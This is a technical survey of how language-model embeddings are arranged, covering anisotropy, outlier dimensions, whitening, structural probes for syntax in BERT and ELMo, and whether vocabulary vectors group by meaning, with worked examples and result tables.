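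These pushes add up if the final vectors lie on one side of the origin. Suppose there are only two final vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a rare token has probability 0.01 at both. The first pushes it by η(−0.03, −0.01) and the second by η(−0.03, 0.01), for a total of η(−0.06, 0). Every other rare token moves in the same direction, whatever it means. If the final vectors were (3, 1) and (−3, −1) instead, the pushes would cancel.

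Gao and colleagues considered a token that never occurs in the training text. They proved that if some direction makes an obtuse angle with every final vector, the penalty keeps falling however far the token's vector moves in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final vectors, the smallest region without dents that encloses them all, does not contain the origin.

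Layer normalisation makes that condition likely. It shifts and scales each vector so that its coordinates average zero, then multiplies coordinate *i* by a learned number gᵢ and adds another, bᵢ. All the resulting vectors satisfy

Σᵢ hᵢ/gᵢ = Σᵢ bᵢ/gᵢ

Every final vector lies on the flat sheet described by this equation, which misses the origin unless the right-hand side is zero. Moving a token's vector directly away from the sheet lowers the token's score in every context.

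Real tokens occur at least occasionally, and a further theorem covers them. Let ε be the share of sentences that contain a given token. The other sentences all push the token towards one best position, and the theorem limits how far the ε share can pull it away. The squared distance is at most

4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

where α is the smallest curvature of the penalty on sentences without the token, B limits the size of the penalty on sentences with it, and β limits how sharply that second penalty can curve downwards. If all three equal 1, a token in one sentence in a thousand can end up at most about 0.06 away. For a token in one sentence in ten, the limit is about 0.7. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their best positions almost coincide and both end up near them.

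The evidence came from an English-to-German translation network. Gao and colleagues projected its word vectors onto a plane without centring them and found that they formed a narrow cone on one side of the origin. Nearly all pairs of words had positive cosine similarity. By contrast, vectors from word2vec spread around the origin, as did the output vectors of a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

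They did not study BERT, whose output step could weaken the effect. That step adds a separate learned number to each token's score, so training can make a rare token less probable without moving its vector. Still, Hadfield found the 994 unused entries in BERT's vocabulary bunched closely together, which fits the prediction for tokens that never occur.

### Anisotropy

The cone is an example of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly. The usual measure is the average cosine over all pairs in a random sample of *n* vectors:

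A = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The average cosine between vectors is near 0 when their directions are evenly spread and 1 when they all point the same way. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) sampled 2,000 vectors from each of several models, using Wikipedia text and the final layer for models with layers. The average cosine was 0.821 for BERT-base, 0.954 for RoBERTa-base and 0.997 for GPT-2, an autoregressive model. Static vectors were much closer to an even spread, with 0.192 for GloVe and 0.059 for word2vec.

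A cosine of 0.8 between two of BERT's vectors therefore doesn't indicate that the words are related. It is slightly below what two vectors picked at random would typically give, and the standard deviation across pairs was 0.068.

A single coordinate can produce an average cosine like BERT's. In an invented model, the first coordinate is always 59 and the other 767 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The dot product of two vectors is about 59² = 3,481, and the squared length of each is about 3,481 + 767 = 4,248, so their cosine is about 0.82. Without the first coordinate, the average cosine would be zero. Ono and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel, who found in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity in models like BERT.

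A centred PCA picture of this invented model would look perfectly even, because subtracting the average removes a coordinate that never changes. Raw vectors can therefore be highly anisotropic even when their PCA picture looks ordinary. Anisotropy does affect nearest-neighbour lists based on cosine, and t-SNE or UMAP pictures that use cosine to find neighbours.

Anisotropy figures also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Averaging ten vectors from the invented model into one would leave the constant coordinate unchanged and cancel much of the variation in the other coordinates, raising the average cosine from 0.82 to 0.98. Figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same layer and the same kind of average.

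### Outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT-type models are easily disrupted by removing a very small number of coordinates from their layers' outputs. These coordinates, called outlier dimensions, have unusually large weights in the normalisation step that ends each layer, and are the same in every layer. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* and identified coordinates 308 and 381 in BERT-base, and 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base.

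They first trained BERT further on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then set the normalisation weights of chosen coordinates to zero in all 12 layers. Accuracy fell from 84.5% for the full model to 81.4% without coordinate 308, 73.2% without 381, and 58.4% without both. Removing two random coordinates made no difference. The two outliers involve only 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters.

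Kovaleva and colleagues also removed the outliers before the extra training instead of after it, and the model recovered fully. So a trained network relies heavily on these coordinates, but it can learn to do without them. Someone drawing a picture can also see how much of the layout depends on coordinates 308 and 381 by leaving them out of the saved vectors, which doesn't change the model.

Puccetti and colleagues linked both outlier coordinates to token frequency. They ran Wikipedia text through BERT and correlated the size of each coordinate with how often the token occurred in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher for the two outliers than for random coordinates, but it varied by layer. For 308, it was strong in the first layers and faded later. For 381, it was near zero in the first and last layers and peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also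 did the most damage. The overall trend held when they left out the special markers at the start and end of each text, which are very frequent. RoBERTa's two outliers followed the same two patterns. An outlier can therefore sort the dots by frequency in one layer and correlate only weakly with frequency a few layers later.

Puccetti and colleagues also masked 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and had BERT restore them. Without its outliers, BERT chose very common tokens more often than the full model did, and rare tokens less often. Its attention in the tenth layer also no longer focused strongly on punctuation and special markers.

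The paper's title attributes the outliers to frequency, but its evidence is mostly correlational. The paper also covers networks that don't process words. Neither the protein-sequence network nor the audio network had outliers. Both have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 units, so this fits the idea that a large vocabulary with many rare tokens causes outliers. But an image network did have outliers, which word frequency cannot explain, and removing two coordinates cut its accuracy on a 100-category image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

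An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2023) provisionally attributes the large values in single coordinates to Adam, the standard method for adjusting a network's numbers during training. Adam scales the adjustments separately for each coordinate, which gives individual coordinates a special status they would otherwise lack. Experiments in the article ruled out two other possible causes, layer normalisation and rounding errors. The explanations based on Adam and word frequency may both be right. Adam could explain why large values gather in single coordinates instead of along slanted directions, and word frequency could explain what those coordinates come to track in a language model.

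### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are all transformers, which are networks built from attention layers. Two papers from 2024 have opposing titles: *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, by Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, and *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, by Machina and Mercer. According to Bernas and colleagues' summary of the first paper, attention itself may produce anisotropy. If so, the training objective is not the only cause.

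The dispute is partly about what "inherent" means. One counterexample refutes the claim that every transformer must be strongly anisotropic, but not the weaker claim that attention tends to produce anisotropy, which training could strengthen or weaken. Ono and colleagues' measurements support the weaker claim. They found that a version of RoBERTa trained further to spread sentences apart has an average cosine of 0.475, compared with 0.954 for the original, although the design is the same. Shravan found similarly wide variation in the vocabulary vectors of six recent autoregressive models, one of which was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next. GloVe is also mildly anisotropic despite having no attention layers, so attention can't be the only cause.

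Bernas and colleagues propose an explanation based on how vectors move during training. They saved the vocabulary vectors at many points after the early phase and measured how far each token strayed from its own average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of autoregressive models, frequent tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. (A later section returns to how frequency effects arise during training.)

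Their argument is that a token confined to a small space reveals little about the shape of the surface around it. Let *r* be a distance along a curved surface, *t* the straight-line distance between the same two points, and κ a measure of curvature. For small distances,

t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12

On a circle of radius 1, where κ is 1, the straight-line distance between two points 1 unit apart along the curve is about 4% shorter than the distance along it. For points 0.1 apart, the difference is only 0.04%, so the curve is practically straight. Frequent tokens stay within such short distances, so the curved directions hardly show in their vectors. Training then mostly strengthens the flat directions, and the cloud stretches along them. In support of this, the researchers found that training updates were concentrated more in the directions along which a model's internal vectors varied locally than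 in an equal number of perpendicular directions.

The evidence is weakest for masked models. In EuroBERT, a multilingual masked model, the correlation between frequency and straying was about −0.2 for the smaller version but 0.1 for the larger one. Bernas and colleagues regard this as a weaker form of the same effect, because the smallest and largest distances still shifted slightly in the expected direction. They suggest that the difference arises because EuroBERT's training hides half of the tokens and because its makers balanced the text across languages. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The theory also assumes that the vectors lie near a smooth surface in every small neighbourhood, and Robinson and colleagues found tokens in four autoregressive models for which that is doubtful.

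### Does anisotropy do harm?

Researchers at first treated anisotropy as a defect. It harms any method that uses raw cosines to measure meaning, such as the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two groups of words are to pleasant and unpleasant words. Ono and colleagues ran ten of these tests on seven models before and after correcting for anisotropy. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2's uncorrected vectors, weapons were closer to the pleasant words than musical instruments were, and the correction reversed the order.

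A direction that all the vectors share affects a trained classifier much less, because the classifier can learn to ignore it. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared different ways of turning a sentence into one vector, including the average of its tokens and the special marker at its start. They fed each version to simple classifiers on 216 language tasks and found that cosine similarity did not predict which vectors held the same usable information. In Electra, a relative of BERT, the average and the marker performed about equally well on grammar and meaning, although they were nearly at right angles. The two were very close in a multilingual RoBERTa but performed very differently.

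Some anisotropy may be useful. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that a perfectly even spread of vectors is not always compatible with the distinct clusters that many tasks need. They also cite work in which models did better when training kept or increased the anisotropy. They warn, however, that the geometry visible in a picture may mostly reflect syntax and frequency instead of meaning.

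### Corrections

One remedy is to change the training so that it pushes the word vectors apart. Gao and colleagues did this by adding the average cosine between all pairs of vectors to the training penalty. This improved their language model and raised translation scores by about one point on a standard scale. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this addition isn't enough, since the vectors can still collapse into a cone under certain conditions.

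For a model that already exists, the remedy has to work on the saved vectors. The mildest is centring. Mu and Viswanath went further and also removed the first few principal components:

v′ = (v − μ) − Σₖ ⟨v − μ, uₖ⟩ uₖ

where the uₖ are the directions to remove. Shravan reports that this improved performance on later tasks. However, it deletes everything along those directions, and the user has to decide how many to remove. In the earlier toy example, the centred points were (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Removing the first component, the rising diagonal, moves the first two points to (0, 0), where nothing distinguishes them any more. If the rising diagonal reflected only frequency, this would be an improvement. If it also reflected a difference in meaning, that difference would be lost.

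Whitening keeps all the directions but gives them equal variance. With Σ as the covariance matrix,

z = Σ^(−1/2) (v − μ)

which divides the spread along each principal direction by its standard deviation. In the toy example the standard deviations are 2 and 1, so (2, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (1, −1) stays where it is. All four points are then equally far from the centre. Ono and colleagues whitened several models and checked the result against people's ratings of how similar pairs of words or sentences are. The numbers below are rank correlations with those ratings, before and after whitening:

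| Model | Word pairs (WordSim-353) | Word pairs (SimLex-999) | Sentence pairs (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| GloVe | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.297 → 0.380 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

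GPT-2, the most anisotropic model, gained the most from whitening. Both masked models improved on word pairs, which suggests that their vectors held more information about similarity than raw cosines captured. On sentence pairs, BERT got worse and RoBERTa stayed about the same, so whitening does not always help. It also makes a later PCA useless, because all directions then have equal variance.

Whitening does not remove the effect of frequency either. The length of a whitened vector equals the distance *d* that Li computed, which still separated rare tokens from common ones in the lower layers. Whitening changes how much each direction contributes to the cosine.

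The result also depends on how the average and the covariance count the words. A list of vocabulary vectors counts each token once, so the many rare tokens dominate. Frequency-weighted whitening instead counts each token in proportion to its use:

μ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ and Σ = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − μ)(vᵢ − μ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the share of token *i* in running text. Suppose 10 common tokens have the value 0 on some coordinate, 90 rare tokens have the value 1, and the common ones make up 90% of all text. Counting each token once gives an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so whitening puts the common tokens at −3 and the rare ones at about 0.3. With weights, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is again 0.3, which puts the common tokens at about −0.3 and the rare ones at 3. The gap is the same, but the centre has moved from the rare tokens to the common ones. A sample of contextual vectors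 from ordinary text, like Li's, has these weights built in, because common tokens appear in it more often.

### Frequency as information

A model that predicts words needs information about how common they are, although all these corrections treat frequency as noise. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight autoregressive models and found that outlier dimensions in the last layer often help the model favour common words. Each model predicted the next token for 50,000 passages. The correct token was *the* or *a* 7.5% of the time, so favouring common words is a sensible default.

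*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* reports that Pythia-12b has 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120 in its last layer. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only the 36 outliers and set everything else to zero, accuracy was 4.7%. The model then predicted just 195 different tokens and chose *the* in 15,272 of the 50,000 cases. Keeping 36 random dimensions instead gave an accuracy under 0.1%. The outliers raise the scores of common tokens, and the other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context. Five of the eight models behaved this way, while opt-13b, gemma-9b and stable-12b differed in some ways.

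BERT, by contrast, predicted common tokens more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the different definitions of an outlier may explain the discrepancy. Puccetti and colleagues removed coordinates throughout BERT's layers, while Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer, most of whose outliers are not outliers in earlier layers. The finding that outliers promote common words therefore doesn't carry over to masked models. The broader point still applies, because BERT also has to choose among common and rare words, and removing its outliers made those choices worse.

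Whether to correct for frequency depends on what the picture is for. A picture meant to show what the model uses for its predictions should keep the effect of frequency, with the dots coloured by frequency so that readers can recognise it. For a question about meaning, such as whether animals and tools form separate groups, comparing words of similar frequency is safer than deleting directions associated with frequency, because those directions may also contain information about meaning.

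## Does grammar appear in the arrangement?

The raw token vectors of words in the same class, such as nouns or prepositions, can lie near one another. Distances between the vectors of words in a sentence may also reflect its grammatical structure, but this is clear only after researchers train a probe to find it, so part of the result may come from the probe rather than the model.

### Parts of speech

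Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*, looked for word classes without training on any grammatical labels. They used the Penn Treebank, about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* in which every word has one of 45 hand-checked grammatical tags. They ran the text through a multilingual version of BERT, averaged each word's vectors across the layers, and sorted the words into 45 groups with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of a set number of centres. They then gave each group the most common tag among its members, which was correct for 72.4% of the words. K-means used the full vectors, so the groups can't be an artefact of reducing their dimensions.

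Brown clustering, a much older method based on neighbouring words, scored 65.6% on the same test. When Gupta and colleagues trained a small network to compress BERT's vectors and tighten the groups at the same time, still without labels, the score rose to 77.6%. The best specialised system they listed reached 80.8%. With 12 broader tags, their method averaged 75.7% across ten languages, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier method.

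Part of the 72.4% probably reflects word identity rather than grammar. All occurrences of *the* start from the same vocabulary vector and have the same tag, so a group containing only *the* gets a perfect score. Running the same clustering on an untrained BERT would show how large this part is. Words such as *bear* are a better test because their class depends on the sentence.

There is still good reason to expect a model that fills gaps to distinguish word classes. Mickus (2024), in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, points out that such a model has to spread its probability over all the words that could fill a given position. In "I am teaching", the last word could also be *writing*, *dancing* or *fabulous*. *Fabulous* is an adjective, so the words that fit one gap don't all belong to the same part of speech. But *fabulous* doesn't fit many other gaps that *writing* fits, and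 over millions of sentences these differences add up to something close to the traditional classes.

The separation of function words, such as *the*, *of* and *and*, from content words, such as *bear* and *hammer*, is harder to interpret. Function words are few and very common. Common tokens lie near the centre of RoBERTa's cloud, as Li found, and that alone would place most function words there, whatever their grammar. A fair comparison would match a rare function word such as *whom* with nouns of the same frequency. (A later section looks at a map of a single function word, *the*.)

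### The structural probe

Linguists often describe a sentence as a dependency tree, in which every word except one attaches to another word that governs it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the probe, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." *Chef* is one step from *was* in the tree because it is the subject. *Store* is next to *was* in the text but four steps away in the tree. A reader who ignored the tree might think the store was out of food.

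Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between contextual vectors match these numbers of steps. They didn't expect a match in the raw vectors, which also have to hold a lot of other information. Instead they looked for a matrix *B*, a table of numbers that maps every vector *h* to a new vector *Bh*, such that

‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² ≈ d(i, j)

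where d(i, j) is the number of steps between words *i* and *j* in the tree. They left the language model unchanged and adjusted only *B*, to minimise

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² |

over the training sentences *s* of the Penn Treebank, where |s| is the length of a sentence. The same *B* has to work for every sentence.

A toy example with three coordinates shows what *B* can do. In "Dogs chase cats", both nouns attach to the verb, so the tree is a chain with *chase* in the middle. Suppose the vectors are (0, 0, 9) for *dogs*, (1, 0, 2) for *chase* and (1, 1, 5) for *cats*, where the third coordinate is unrelated to grammar. The squared distances are 50 between *dogs* and *chase*, 10 between *chase* and *cats*, and 18 between *dogs* and *cats*. Linking the two closest pairs would wrongly connect *dogs* to *cats*. If *B* drops the third coordinate, the vectors become (0, 0), (1,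 0) and (1, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, which match the number of steps between each pair in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning scored the probe on new sentences by joining the words of each sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total predicted length, then counting how many of the true links this recovered. They also computed the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of *Bh*, and they checked how often it gave the tree's top word the smallest depth. ELMo, the comparison model in the table, is a slightly older network that produces contextual vectors without attention layers.

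| Vectors | Links recovered | Correlation of distances | Top word found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo, before any context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| The same, through an untrained network | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
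| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |

The first row shows that almost half of the links in English connect neighbouring words, so a score near 50% requires no grammar. The most informative baseline is the untrained network, which has ELMo's design but random numbers in place of the learned ones. The probe still recovered 59.8% of the links from it. BERT-large scored almost 23 points higher, and this gap is the better measure of what training contributed, though it is only approximate because BERT has a different design.

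Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of coordinates in *Bh* and found no further gain beyond 64 or 128, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024. Most of the tree information that the probe can find therefore fits into a small part of the space, which an ordinary PCA picture could easily leave out.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked much better, but did not settle why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) found a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Ordinary distances can represent a chain such as "Dogs chase cats", with the words at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, but they cannot represent a word with three dependents. Each dependent must be 1 away from the governing word and 2 away from the other dependents. The governing word must then lie halfway between the first and second dependents, and also halfway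 between the first and third. This puts the second and third dependents on the same spot, when they should be 2 apart.

Squared distances avoid this problem. If the governing word is at (0, 0, 0) and its dependents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every dependent is at a squared distance of 1 from the governing word and 2 from each of the other dependents. The same construction works for any tree if every link has a length of 1 and its own direction, at a right angle to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, two words joined by a path of *m* links are then at a squared distance of *m*. A sentence of *n* words needs *n* − 1 directions. Coenen and colleagues also proved that for any power of the distance below 2, some tree won't fit. Powers above 2 can work too, but the researchers knew of no simple way to describe the resulting arrangement.

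The directions can even be random, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between the ends of a path of four random steps of length 1 averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A network could therefore build an approximate tree by placing each word a random step away from the word that governs it, without coordinating the whole sentence. The arrangement is therefore easy to produce, though this doesn't show that BERT produces it this way.

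Coenen and colleagues drew trees from BERT-large by applying *B* to the vectors of layer 16 and flattening the result with PCA, which they found easier to interpret than t-SNE or UMAP. For "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", the picture resembled both the ideal tree and a tree built from random steps, but not a set of randomly placed points. However, *B* had already been fitted to human-made trees, so the picture is not independent evidence that the raw vectors form a tree.

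The links also varied in length. In an ideal tree every squared length is 1, but the average ranged by type of link from about 1.2, such as between a verb and its particle (*give up*), to about 2.5, such as between a passive verb and its auxiliary (*was eaten*). Prepositions were closer than expected to the words they relate to. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's geometry contains quantitative information about grammar that a dependency tree lacks. Differences this regular are unlikely to be noise, though some may come from the way the probe is fitted.

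### Layers

Syntax trees are clearest in the middle layers. Hewitt and Manning's scores peaked around layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large. Gupta and colleagues also got their best word classes from the middle layers when they clustered without labels, but classifiers trained with labels did about equally well at every layer. Clustering is the better guide to which layer to plot, because a trained classifier can pick out information that has little effect on the overall distances between vectors.

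*Derivational Probing* (2025) tracked separate parts of the syntax tree through the layers of BERT-base and BERT-large. In "The concert caused a major stir", the link between *the* and *concert* lies inside a phrase, while the links from *caused* to *concert* and *stir* form the skeleton of the clause. For each kind of link, the researchers calculated an average layer number, weighting each layer by how much it improved the probe's score. If a score rises from 40 to 60 in layer 2 and from 60 to 70 in layer 5, the average is (20 × 2 + 10 × 5)/30 = 3. Phrases had lower averages than clause skeletons in both models, which suggests that BERT assembles sentences from the bottom up. But links inside phrases also tend to be shorter, so the difference may arise partly because BERT connects nearby words before distant ones.

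The layer at which the clause skeleton formed was related to BERT's choice of verb forms. The researchers compared sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" with versions that had *avoids* instead. BERT-base gave the correct version a higher probability in 984 of 1,000 cases, and the skeleton formed at different layers in those cases than in the 16 failures. With so few failures, this finding is tentative.

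### Does the probe find grammar or learn it?

A probe trained on thousands of correct answers might learn the task itself and use the vectors only to identify the words. It could learn that *the* is a determiner, for instance, from any vector that distinguishes *the* from other words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences, so that *bear* might always count as an adverb. No language model could have learned these tags from text. A probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They defined

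selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested several kinds of probe on the first layer of ELMo. The real tasks were to give each word one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags, and to find the word that governs it. In the control version of the second task, each word always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, depending on a random draw.

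| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Tags | Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Tags | Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Tags | Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Governing word | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Governing word | Network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

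The linear probe and the large network were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network could memorise random tags nearly as well as real ones. Its accuracy therefore reveals little about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to keep such networks from memorising, did not reliably help, while shrinking the network did. (A bilinear probe scores pairs of words with a single matrix.)

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe predicted part-of-speech tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), and nearly as accurately from an untrained network (96.3%). But selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4) than for the first (26.0) or the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the second may represent part of speech better even though the probe was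 less accurate there.

Control task results can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task depends only on the probe. It also depends on the vectors, because random tags are easier to learn from vectors that make words easy to identify. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the vectors lack grammar. Control tasks remain in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

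Hewitt and Liang tested classifiers on ELMo, not the structural probe on BERT. The evidence against memorisation by the structural probe comes mainly from its baselines. Context-free vectors identify words well, yet the probe recovered only 26.8% of the links from them. The probe is also a poor parser by design. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), an equally simple parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages. Hewitt and Manning had expected stronger probes to parse better, and say they aimed to test a strict claim about distances between all pairs of words. That claim holds up well as an approximation. Testing whether BERT uses the trees when it fills gaps requires experiments that remove grammatical information, which a later section covers.

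### Type and direction of relations

Distances leave out much of a sentence's grammar. In both "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs", each noun is one step from the verb in the tree, so the distances don't show which noun is the subject. Adding the depth probe shows which word governs which, but not the type of relation.

The missing information may lie in the directions of the links, so *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) studied the mapped vectors *Bh* themselves as well as the distances between them. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the resulting idea that if an adjective modifies a noun, the difference between their mapped vectors encodes that relation. Adjective–noun links would then tend to point one way and subject–verb links another. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses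 the same gap in the structural probe with a new probe designed to recover the type and direction of each link as well as its presence.

Coenen and colleagues found relation types in BERT's attention weights too. BERT-base has 144 of these weights for each ordered pair of words, one from each attention unit. A linear classifier using only these weights was 85.8% accurate at detecting whether two words were linked, compared with 50% for guessing. A second classifier was 71.9% accurate at identifying the type of link, out of 30. It found 95% of the links between a determiner and its noun but only 8% of those between a verb and an adverbial clause. Pictures of token vectors don't show attention weights, but the weights help to explain how grammatical information could get into the vectors.

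The geometry also carries over between languages. Li describes a single structural probe that recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT in all the languages tested, which suggests that the languages share a region of the space for grammar. He also describes a 2020 comparison of two annotation schemes, Universal Dependencies and SUD. In "to the store", Universal Dependencies treats *store* as the governing word, while SUD treats *to* as the governing word. BERT and ELMo fitted Universal Dependencies better in most languages. A probe's score therefore depends partly on which theory of grammar supplied the trees, and when a probe misses a link, the model may encode a different structure from the annotated one rather than lack structure.

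### Where the probes fail

A probe's overall score can hide large differences in accuracy between relations. In Coenen and colleagues' test data, three relations (determiners, prepositions and the objects of prepositions) made up a third of the 150,000 links. A probe that did well on these could miss most adverbial clauses and still have a decent average. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) addresses this by training a structural probe at each layer without relation labels, then counting the recovered links separately for each of 42 relations.

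*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes make more errors as the linked words get farther apart in the sentence and as the link gets deeper in the tree. They therefore do worst where a tree is most useful, as with *chef* and *was*. The predictability of the words had almost no effect, which counts against the idea that the probes only pick up familiar word combinations. The probes still did far better than a baseline that used only the distance between words in the sentence, and they matched the trees better than the raw vectors did.

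The paper offers two possible reasons for the errors. The training sentences are strongly skewed towards links between neighbouring words, so *B* may be biased towards short links. The model may also store grammar along curved surfaces, which no linear map can straighten without distortion. In either case, the vectors could contain more grammar than the probe's scores indicate.

Newer models show the same rise and fall across layers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained 13 probes on large language models, using English text from the web. Scores rose to a plateau in the middle of each network and declined moderately near the output. At their best, the probes recovered 56% to 67% of the links, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.76 between predicted and true distances. These figures are lower than BERT's from 2019, but the text and annotation scheme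 differed, so they don't show that the newer models represent grammar worse.

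## Do words and word senses group by meaning?

Some kinds of tokens, such as numbers and months, lie near others of the same kind among BERT's vocabulary vectors. The contextual vectors of a single word also separate partly by sense. In both cases, the distances reflect more than meaning, including how common a word is or what a sentence is about.

### The vocabulary cloud

The tuft in the PCA picture of BERT's vocabulary consists of numbers, and the other two methods divide it further. In *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, tokens such as *70s* and *80s* lie near the related years on the curve of four-digit years. In the UMAP picture, round numbers such as 1000, 1500 and 5000 lie apart from the years and closer to the three-digit numbers, which split roughly by whether they start with 1.

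BERT receives only an index number for each token, so nothing in its input shows that 1500 and 1850 both have four digits. Spelling therefore can't explain the groups, and they probably reflect how texts use the tokens. The same explanation applies to number words, where *million* and *billion* are closer to adjectives, while *five* and *seventh* are closer to other tokens for small, exact amounts.

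Other kinds of words also form groups. In *Visualising large language model embeddings*, Macijauskas (2024) used t-SNE to plot 2,000 consecutive entries from the vocabulary of the same version of BERT. Months, numbers and countries formed visible groups. He coloured the dots using his own word lists, and the country list also included *state*, *world*, *california* and *york*, so that group is better described as places and nationalities. He did not count how many unrelated tokens lay among the coloured ones.

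Frequency may still determine the overall layout. In the large loop that Luisto noticed in many UMAP pictures, rare word fragments seemed to lie along the top and more common words along the bottom. Months and numbers are also unusually tidy categories, whose members can replace one another in many sentences. Most of the vocabulary is words like *bear*, *honey* and *argue*, and testing whether those group by meaning requires a measurement.

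### Agreement with human ratings

The usual measure is the rank correlation between people's ratings of word pairs and the cosines between the words' vectors. It is 1 if the ratings and cosines put the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Ono and colleagues also used this measure to test whitening.

How closely word vectors match human ratings depends on what people were rating. *Bear* and *wolf* are similar, whereas *bear* and *honey* are related but not similar. SimLex-999 measures similarity, and MTurk-771 mostly measures relatedness. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared a newer method with several older models. Among the older models, BERT agreed best with SimLex-999 (correlation 0.581), while FastText, which produces static word vectors, agreed best with MTurk-771 (0.753).

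Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found a similar contrast. He collected the vectors of each word from many sentences and used their first principal component as a single vector for the word. The correlations were as follows (MEN is another collection of relatedness ratings, and WordSim-353 mixes the two kinds):

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | MEN |
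|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.216 |
| FastText | 0.239 | 0.432 | 0.239 |
| BERT-base, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.200 |
| BERT-base, layer 2 | 0.320 | 0.383 | 0.166 |
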